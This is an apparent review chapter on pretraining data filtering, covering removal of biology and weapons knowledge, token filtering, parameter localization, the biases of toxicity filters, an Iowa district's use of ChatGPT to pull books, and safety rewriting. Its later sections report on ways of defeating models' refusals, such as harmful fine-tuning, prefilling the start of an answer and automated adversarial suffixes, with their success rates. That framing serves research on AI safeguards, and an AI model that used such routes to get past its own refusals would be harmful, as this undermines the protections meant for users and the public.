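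| Test | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, plus the classifier in the final stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the three biology tests, so the model trained with the keyword filter showed no measurable knowledge on the strictest of them. General ability hardly changed. The keyword filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, and the version with the classifier lowered it by almost nothing. The higher average in the last column comes mainly from a test of guessing the final word of a passage, and there is no obvious reason why removing virology should help with that.

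### Why multiple-choice tests overstate knowledge

Someone who knows no biology and always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, higher than both filtered models. The correct answers are often longer, probably because the question writers took more care over them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much such clues help by showing three language models the four answers without the question. The models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. All three guessed correctly on 405 questions, nearly a third of the test, and the team removed these to make the version in the table's second row.

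The third row uses a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers give it only the question, calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and count the most probable as its choice. The model therefore can't eliminate the odd one out or compare the options' level of detail. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers.

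The cloze test, by contrast, may understate what a model knows. Even the unfiltered model gets only 36% on it, so a model could know a fair amount and still score near chance. The filtered model's knowledge is probably between what its scores of 24% and 35% suggest, which is little but perhaps not zero.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter had removed exam-style text along with the biology. To check, the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents with none of the unwanted biology. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them must come from a difference in knowledge.

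### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, aimed at knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways to detect such material, from matching a list of dangerous names to asking a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether a document broke a set of written rules. Claude did best on test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) But running Claude over a whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller model, which they had fine-tuned on labelled examples and which scored 0.94.

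Chen and colleagues also tried using Claude as a second check after the small classifier. This made the filter useless, and the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without a filter. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. If so, a high F1 score is weak evidence that a filter will work, and finding out requires training a model on the filtered data.

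With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the margin over random guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

About two-thirds of the margin remained. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance in prose, code, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. Mathematics results were noisier, with gains at some filter settings and losses at others.

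The effect is modest, partly because the unfiltered model had learned so little. On the full WMDP-Bio test, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed nearly half of a much larger margin, though the models and questions were different.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is imprecise because one document can contain both text to remove and text to keep. One web page that Rathi and Radford used, an article on growing vegetables in water, mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter must either remove the gardening advice along with these mentions or keep both. Their document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. They also found that 77% of all pages had at least one medical token.

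Marking individual tokens is harder than marking pages, since "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security. Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to recognisable subjects such as drug research. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then marked neighbouring tokens that weakly activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" was included, not just "catheter". This method was too slow for a full training set, so they used its results to train a small, fast classifier that reads text in both directions.

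Rathi and Radford tried both skipping the loss on the marked tokens, so that the model still reads them as context, and replacing them with placeholders. They asked their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters, how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly answered that it comes from contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering also attributed it to food, but confused botulism with other kinds of food poisoning. The model trained without loss on medical tokens attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with those tokens hidden described a cell dividing repeatedly. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

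### What "7,000 times" measures

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford ask how much less computation an unfiltered model would have needed to be equally bad at medicine. Suppose a filtered model trains with an amount of computation C_f and ends with a certain loss on medical papers. The unfiltered models show how loss falls as computation grows, and from that curve one can read off C_b, the amount at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. Then

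slowdown = C_f / C_b

For the largest models the slowdown was over 7,000 with hidden tokens and about 30 with document filtering.

These figures can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so a 1.8-billion-parameter model with hidden tokens predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent is around 330 million. The smallest model they compared had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the curve below that size, and it is less certain than the very large gap between the two methods.

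The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to a model learning medicine from text without medical content. Fine-tuning the model on the missing medical papers takes far less computation.

Loss also overstates how well methods that act on individual tokens work, because those methods change the loss on exactly the words the test measures. This bias, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge, is why the exam questions and written answers matter.

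In smaller models, the filter was also about ten times less effective on the same measure when loss skipping began only after the first 40% of training.

### How much biology goes too

Rathi and Radford wanted their models to lose medical knowledge but keep biology. With 521-million-parameter models, they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, either by filtering individual tokens or by removing whole documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more biology. In the largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice biology questions but did not affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

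Some of this loss follows from their broad definition of medicine, which includes virology, immunology and human physiology, all subjects a biology student would expect to study.

A separate test had less favorable results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters, using each method to remove 20% of the tokens. They then measured the loss on correct answers to exam questions. The table shows how much each method raised this loss compared with an unfiltered model.

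| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Token filtering reduced models' performance in both medicine and biology more than twice as much as document filtering did. With both methods, performance fell about three times as much in medicine as in biology. This suggests that token filtering's advantage may be small when models have to answer questions, though it doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at equal medical loss and on scientific papers.

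Glarou and Jaggi propose a method called suppression, which also uses the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction, so that the model assigns lower probability to the most medical of these documents. In the billion-parameter model, this harmed performance in medicine about seven times as much as in biology. The benefit seems to depend on model size, because in their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression raised the biology loss by 1.01.

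### Larger models lose more

In experiments so far, as models get larger, unfiltered ones improve on the removed subject faster than filtered ones do. Larger models therefore do not appear to make up for the missing material by working it out from hints in the remaining text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models also learn the specifics of a subject, for which they need the removed documents.

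The trend also holds outside human language. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models with and without viral proteins. For viral proteins, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects rose by 0.196 from the smallest model (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion) with unfiltered training data, but by only 0.071 with filtered data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

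Filtering affected some virus families much more than others. In the largest model, it lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 overall, but most of that drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The drop was only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, although the filter had removed every known viral protein in the data. Maiwald and colleagues also found that, when models predicted missing parts of a sequence, filtering did the most harm on the families that the unfiltered model had handled best. A developer who is worried about flu should therefore test the filtered model on flu rather than rely on an overall score for viruses.

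None of this rules out a reversal at the scale of the strongest current models. Rathi and Radford think a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Knowledge in parameters that can be deleted

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. To provide that knowledge to the laboratory but not to the public, a developer would have to train a second model. Knowledge localization avoids this by training one model on all the data while confining the unwanted knowledge to a particular set of parameters. The developer can keep those parameters in a version for trusted users and set them to zero in the public version.

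Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled "biology", only the reserved parameters changed. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They treated the remaining text as unlabelled, and on it all parameters were active and could change.

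The method copes with labelling mistakes better than filtering, which lets the model learn from all the text that the labels miss. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in biology, a biology article that nobody labelled also changes mainly those parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to delete. They withheld the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of that amount.

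On Wikipedia, deleting the reserved parameters removed more of the model's knowledge of biology than filtering out the biology articles did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Deleting the parameters also preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the broader filter did, but the model needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

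Roland and colleagues add a separate module to the network for each restricted subject. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a new run for each. When every document had a correct label, removing modules worked about as well as filtering.

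With labels on only half the data, the modules did clearly better than filtering. Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size and measure how far through its training the ordinary model was when it reached the same loss on the removed subjects. It was 85% of the way through for filtering and 60% for the modules. A model that matches an ordinary one 60% of the way through training still knows a fair amount about virology, however. Roland and colleagues also don't know how instruction tuning and other later training would affect the separation.

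### What developers disclose

By 2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all mentioned efforts to filter harmful material from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of what they had removed, how they had found it, how much there was, or how they had checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, still often omit how much data was filtered and how much computation the filtering used. This makes it hard to compare developers' filters. Chen and colleagues explain Anthropic's method in some detail, but they report on experimental models, not a released version of Claude.

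Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders can test claims like these. If a developer says only that it filtered "harmful" content, outsiders don't know which subjects to test, and a low score could mean either that the filter worked or that the model was never good at the subject.

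Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of removed documents would help an attacker find harmful material. But O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered material and still published their code, their models and the share of documents they had removed.

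## What do filters remove by mistake, and whose writing is lost?

Suppose that 1% of a million documents are harmful, and that a filter removes 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. It removes 9,500 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the 59,000 documents it removes are harmful.

That 16% is the filter's precision, and the 95% is its recall. If p is the share of documents that are harmful, r the recall and f the share of harmless documents that the filter flags, then

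precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Precision is low here mainly because harmful documents are rare. If 10% of the documents were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 68%. The biology filter's keyword search helps precision because a larger share of the documents it passes to the classifier are harmful.

A classifier usually scores each document, and the developer chooses a cut-off and removes the documents that score above it. The middle row below is the filter just described, and the other rows show what a higher or lower cut-off might do.

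| Cut-off | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Harmful documents left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% | 2,000 |
| Middle | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 500 |
| Low | 9,900 | 198,000 | 5% | 100 |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one catches 400 more harmful documents but also deletes 148,500 more harmless ones. That tradeoff might be worth making for weapons instructions, but it is hard to justify for insults.

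Developers can make this trade without noticing much damage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models, used a keyword filter deliberately designed to miss little of the target text, even if it also caught other material. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, yet the models trained on what remained did about as well as others on general tests. But developers can learn little from such tests about whose writing was removed, and filters don't make mistakes at random.

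### Word lists and toxicity scores in 2021

C4 is a collection of about 365 million web pages that developers have used to train several well-known models. Its makers deleted every page containing any word on a public list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The list had removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by subject, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

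Dodge and colleagues couldn't tell who had written each page, so they estimated its dialect from its wording. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The list only partly explains why African American English is so scarce in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of the finished collection, and on these figures it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

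The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample the team read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore ones the list was meant to remove, but the mistakes included pages about same-sex marriage.

A classifier that scores toxicity can consider context, but it learns from the judgements of the people who labelled its examples. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, give two reasons why such classifiers flag harmless text. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. And because so much abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in toxic examples, so a classifier may learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of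 toxicity.

Xu and colleagues tested four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One method roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With another method, the model's perplexity on African American English rose from about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. All four methods changed a finished model or its outputs, so the results don't show what a pretraining filter does.

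Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested pretraining filters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They scored C4 with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and trained models on the text that remained after filtering at three cut-offs. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic, according to Perspective.

| Remove documents scoring above | Documents kept | Chance of a toxic continuation |
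| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

The lowest cut-off removed more than three-quarters of the documents in C4, although only 0.6% scored 0.5 or higher. The model trained on the remaining documents predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model a third its size trained on unfiltered data.

Filtering also worsened models' predictions of text about women and ethnic minorities more than text about men and European Americans. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Predictions of African American English also worsened more than those of White-aligned English. Perspective's toxicity scores became less reliable after strong filtering. Human raters found most of the outputs it still scored as highly toxic harmless, and 30% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored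 above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

But filtering did reduce toxicity as people judge it. For prompts in African American English, raters' average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 with the strictest filter. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of small models, found that removing the 3.39% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. There are good reasons to remove text that really is abusive, so the case against these filters is mostly about their errors.

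### What later audits found

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They counted mentions of real people and checked which ones each filter removed. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
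| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The filters aimed at harm removed women more often than men from the same background. Part of this was intended, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. Other removals are harder to defend, since the slur list's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to". The bowdlerized *Huckleberry Finn*, which replaces the slur with "slave", would match that list often.

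The last two rows are quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source. They removed far more text but were poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia filter cut 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that other filters flagged as toxic, so deleting sentences at random would have worked better. The study counts the people a text mentions rather than its authors, but the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that quality filters of this kind favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that quality filtering seems to stop mattering once there is enough computation, but should still help when computation is scarce.

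*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is the newest audit. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). These rates apply only to sentences already flagged, not to the web as a whole. The slur list flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, because it contains no words specific to transgender people.

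Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including a film review that praised a drag queen and "a blonde baby dyke" as the most compelling characters. That figure is close to the 84% of harmless removals in the example at the start, but it doesn't estimate how often filters err, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that one safety model classed as toxic or demeaning.

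### Discussing a harm and committing it

Many of these errors come from treating discussion of a harmful subject as harmful in itself. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts pages into three classes. A toxic page does or promotes harm, a topical page discusses it, and a safe page does none of these. A guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, while an article on why some people believe the Earth is flat is topical.

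Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of C4 is toxic and 6.8% is topical, meaning that it discusses a harmful subject without being toxic. For hate and violence the figures are 0.3% and 2.8%, so a filter that removed every page on the subject would delete about nine discussions for each toxic page. The topical share is smaller in raw Common Crawl, at 3.4%, probably because C4's other filters remove shopping pages and leave more news. Filtering can therefore raise the overall share of serious discussion even while it deletes some discussions by mistake.

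The HarmFormer classifier separates toxic pages from the rest with an F1 score of 0.85 overall, but only 0.51 for hate and violence. In that category, it misses 56% of the toxic pages, and 41% of the pages it flags are not toxic. It mainly struggles with news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. A page of the annotated *Mein Kampf* would probably be hard to classify for the same reason.

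Even these scores may be too high. The test labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, which itself scored only 0.83 against human labels on 491 pages. The test set also had a much smaller share of safe pages than the web does, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary web pages, for the reason given in the opening example.

### How much do wrong labels weaken a filter?

Rathi and Radford tested how mislabelling affects the removal of medical knowledge. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They made it worse on purpose by switching a random share of its labels from medical to non-medical or the reverse. If a is the original accuracy and s the share switched, the new error rate is

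e = 1 − a(1 − s) − s(1 − a)

The last term is there because switching a wrong label corrects it. With a = 0.89, switching one label in ten raises the error rate to about 19%.

They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was already high. This is a problem for anyone filtering a subject that is harder to recognise than medicine.

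A developer can compensate for a bad classifier with a stricter filter, which removes tokens at a lower score. This removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a large enough model can learn other subjects from what remains. In Rathi and Radford's tests, stricter filtering brought models closer to the goal of knowing little medicine and much else as they grew larger, but it also made them worse at predicting non-medical text. These tests used their best classifier, so it is less certain how far a stricter filter can make up for a bad one.

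A large training set would probably not protect a rare dialect from a filter's mistakes. Random errors affect all writing about equally, but a toxicity classifier may repeatedly make the same mistake about African American English. A model can lose half its text on a common subject and still have enough to learn from, but when a dialect makes up only 0.07% of the text, losing half of it leaves very little.

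Wrong labels could do more damage with suppression, which trains a model to predict selected documents less well, than with filtering. Suppressing a harmless document by mistake would push the model away from useful knowledge rather than just leave the document out. Glarou and Jaggi did not test how sensitive their method is to such errors.

Accurate labels need not be very detailed. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as one trained on labels for single tokens.

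### Nineteen books in Iowa

In May 2023 Iowa enacted Senate File 496, which bars school libraries from holding books that depict sex acts. The Mason City school district didn't want to page through its collection to comply. It explained, "We have more important things to do," according to Hagy (2023) in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*.

According to School Library Journal's *Iowa District Removes 19 Books*, administrators listed commonly challenged books and took off the list those challenged for reasons other than sex. They then asked ChatGPT whether each remaining title in the district's libraries contained "a description or depiction of a sex act", the wording of the law. Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports that the assistant superintendent entered about 50 titles and the district removed 19 books. One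 was *The Handmaid's Tale*, according to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023).

The administrators gave ChatGPT only the titles, so it had to answer from what it had learned about the books in training. For a famous novel, that probably includes reviews and arguments about banning it. A word list is cruder, but it searches the text itself. The choice of titles had a similar weakness because it depended on earlier complaints. An explicit novel that nobody had challenged stayed on the shelf unexamined.

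Reading the books would have corrected any wrong answers, but it would not have saved *The Handmaid's Tale*, which does depict sex acts. Margaret Atwood describes state-enforced rape to condemn it, but the law makes no exception for that purpose. As with C4's word list, one match is enough to remove the whole work.

PEN America called the use of chatbots "a worrisome escalation" and warned that it would speed up censorship. Using ChatGPT may also have saved some books, if a hurried district would otherwise have removed all 50. But although nobody can read billions of web pages, a few librarians could read 50 books, so scale is a weak excuse for using a chatbot here.

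Parents, pupils and authors could see which 19 books the district had removed and argue about them, and the district could put a book back the same day. Someone whose web page is filtered out of training data will probably never find out, because developers disclose so little about their filters. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that filtering a public collection also shapes the models other developers train on it, perhaps without their knowledge.

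Dodge and colleagues gave people some means of contesting what was removed from C4. They published the dataset both with and without the word list's deletions and opened a public page for reporting problems. But developers had already trained models on the filtered version, and restoring a page to the dataset doesn't change those models.

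## What does a model learn from rewritten harmful text?

A filter that deletes a news report because it quotes hate speech also removes the reporting. Rewriting the report could remove the hate speech and keep the rest.

In Safety Pretraining, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful text, producing about 100 billion tokens. Models trained with this text retained their refusals better. It is much less clear that they learned the facts in the original pages, and other experiments suggest that rewriting is a poor way to keep models from learning dangerous technical knowledge.

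### Scoring and rewriting the web

The project gives every page a harm score from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages, and the team used its scores to train a small classifier. A larger model, Qwen 2.5-7B, also scored the pages using the same written rules, and each page received the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful pages but also marks more harmless ones as harmful. The team also tried Llama models as judges, but these often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that people scored 0.

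| Score | What the new model reads |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The original page |
| 1 to 3 | A rewrite that adds context and explains the danger |
| 4 or 5 | A dialogue in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and a moral lesson based on it |

A false alarm usually does less damage with rewriting than with an ordinary filter, because a harmless page with a score of 2 is reworded instead of removed.

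Another model, Llama 3.1-8B, rewrote the milder pages in 12 formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures. In the refusal dialogues, the second speaker had to stay polite and, where possible, suggest an alternative. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher" to make the dialogues more varied. A model then turned the dialogues into articles about why such acts are wrong. These articles probably keep little of what the original pages reported.

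### What happened to the Duluth postcard

The project's published example is the postcard of the 1920 Duluth lynchings. According to its caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging in the picture and the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is website clutter, including a notice that there are no comments.

In the new version, the parent explains to the child that people did "very hurtful things" to others, that these acts were called lynchings, and that they often had to do with racism. The rewrite mentions racism explicitly, whereas the caption leaves readers to infer it. The rewrite also drops the website clutter.

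But the opening lines, which are all the team printed, don't mention that the victims were Black or that people bought the postcards. Leaving out the postcard sales is the greater loss, because a trade in pictures of murder is evidence of how many people accepted the murders, and "some people a long time ago" doesn't convey that. This explanatory rewrite is also partly a milder rewrite, since it describes killing as "very hurtful things."

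The page probably didn't need rewriting. The caption describes an atrocity without approving of it, so it counts as discussion under Mendu and colleagues' distinction between discussing a harm and promoting it. A different format, such as a history lecture, might have kept the town and the date. One example can't show how often the rewrites lose facts like these.

### Adding the ingredients one at a time

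Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text to find out which kinds helped. They then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included refusal training. After this tuning, rewriting seemed to make little difference. The model trained on raw web text carried out 1.6% of harmful requests, and the model whose mixture included all the new text carried out 0.7%.

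The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's refusals, and the models now differed a great deal.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewrites | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
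| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% | −2.1 points |

Removal alone made the model slightly worse at refusing, possibly because it had never seen what it was supposed to refuse (a later section discusses this). Everything the team added afterwards helped. The new text also didn't seem to make the model refuse more often when the team tested it on 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

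For the last step, the paper's text gives a final rate of 20.0%, but its chart shows 23.0%. The chart is probably right, because the same figure appears in the paper's main comparison. The text also calls the moral lessons the largest gain, which is wrong either way, since even a fall from 25.1% to 20.0% would be smaller than either of the two before it. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Maini and colleagues report an overall fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. This confirms the starting figure, but the 8.4% depends on harmfulness tags, which the next section covers, as well as on rewriting.

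Because each mixture includes the one before, the table can't show what each ingredient does alone. The 8.5 points are the effect of adding refusal dialogues to a model already trained on the rewrites, and the dialogues might have had as large an effect without them. Separating three ingredients takes 2³ = 8 models, one for every combination, and the table covers four of these plus the raw-text model. A ninth model, trained on the same amount of model-written text about harmless subjects, would also be useful because tidy educational prose may have its own effect. The 2.1 points for moral lessons could also be due to chance.

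*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) retested the model the project released, which includes the tags. After being fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, it complied more than 75% of the time, as did an ordinary model fine-tuned the same way. The rewritten text seems to help when a customer weakens a model by accident, but not when someone does so deliberately.

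### Starting after a fifth of the training

The original project used the new text from the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was the best time. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewrites and refusals at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or not at all. Until then, each model trained only on pages that the classifier labeled safe.

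With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest, after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe straight after pretraining. After the team fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, the one that started after 20% was the safest. An early start was better only with a generation method that uses the harmfulness tags.

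Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before it can learn much from these lessons. If the lessons come too early, the model may learn shallow rules that later training easily removes. This is a guess that their experiment doesn't test directly. The models that started earlier also read more of the new text in total, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. But those models weren't consistently safer, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

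Timing did not help against every attack. One kind of attack automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. All the models were about equally vulnerable to it with ordinary text generation.

### Do the rewrites preserve facts?

Sam and colleagues also gave their models standard tests, including TriviaQA, a quiz on general knowledge.

| When the rewritten text starts | TriviaQA | Average of seven tests |
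| --- | --- | --- |
| From the beginning | 12.7% | 37.2% |
| After 20% of training | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| After 60% of training | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| Never (safe pages only) | 6.0% | 36.1% |

The model trained with rewrites throughout answered twice as many trivia questions as the model trained only on safe pages. The model that started on rewrites after 60% of training did no better than the safe-only model, even though its remaining 240 billion tokens included rewrites. If the first model did better because rewriting keeps facts that removal loses, the late-starting model should have learned at least some of those facts too.

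In the original project, however, adding rewrites slightly lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Maini and colleagues report scores of 35.2% with raw text, 34.6% with safe pages only, 33.0% after adding rewrites, and 33.3% with refusals and moral lessons as well. They warn that training only on safe pages risks a serious loss of factual knowledge, but in their results it lowered the score by only 0.6 percentage points.

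The two projects used the same model design and much of the same text, yet their comparable models scored 33.3% and 12.7% on the quiz. The most likely explanation is that they ran the quiz differently. If the second team gave its models less help with the format, the models could have failed questions because they didn't know how to give a short answer. The new text is full of people asking and answering questions, so it may have taught the models how to respond to a quiz without teaching them many of the facts.

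TriviaQA is a crude measure here, because few of its questions are likely to depend on the pages that the project rewrote. Asking a model about the Duluth lynchings would test whether it still knows about them. Sam and colleagues also had no model trained on raw text, so their figures can't show how much knowledge a model loses when pages are rewritten instead of left alone.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that these rewrites help a model keep refusing than that they preserve the pages' content.

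### Rewriting a dangerous fact

Rewriting did worse than removal in an artificial setting that Li and colleagues built to study technical knowledge. They wrote training text about drugs and their effects, and decided in advance which sentences would count as harmful. The same fact could count as harmless or harmful depending on the order of the sentence. A sentence that started with a drug and gave its side effect counted as harmless, because patients need to know it. A sentence that started with heart failure and named a drug that causes it counted as harmful, because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug.

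The team trained models with 135 million parameters on several versions of this text, then taught them to refuse the harmful questions. The team tried to get round the refusals either by writing the first word of the answer for the model or by fine-tuning the model on harmless examples.

| Treatment of the harmful sentences | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
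| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting, with the outcome described as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |

Removal failed fairly often because the models could work backwards from the side effects. When the team also removed the sentences about side effects, both attacks almost always failed, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Rewriting probably did worse because the new sentences still connected the drug with the harm. Saying that heart failure is dangerous would not stop a poisoner. A rewrite could leave out the drug's name, but that would amount to removal with some extra words.

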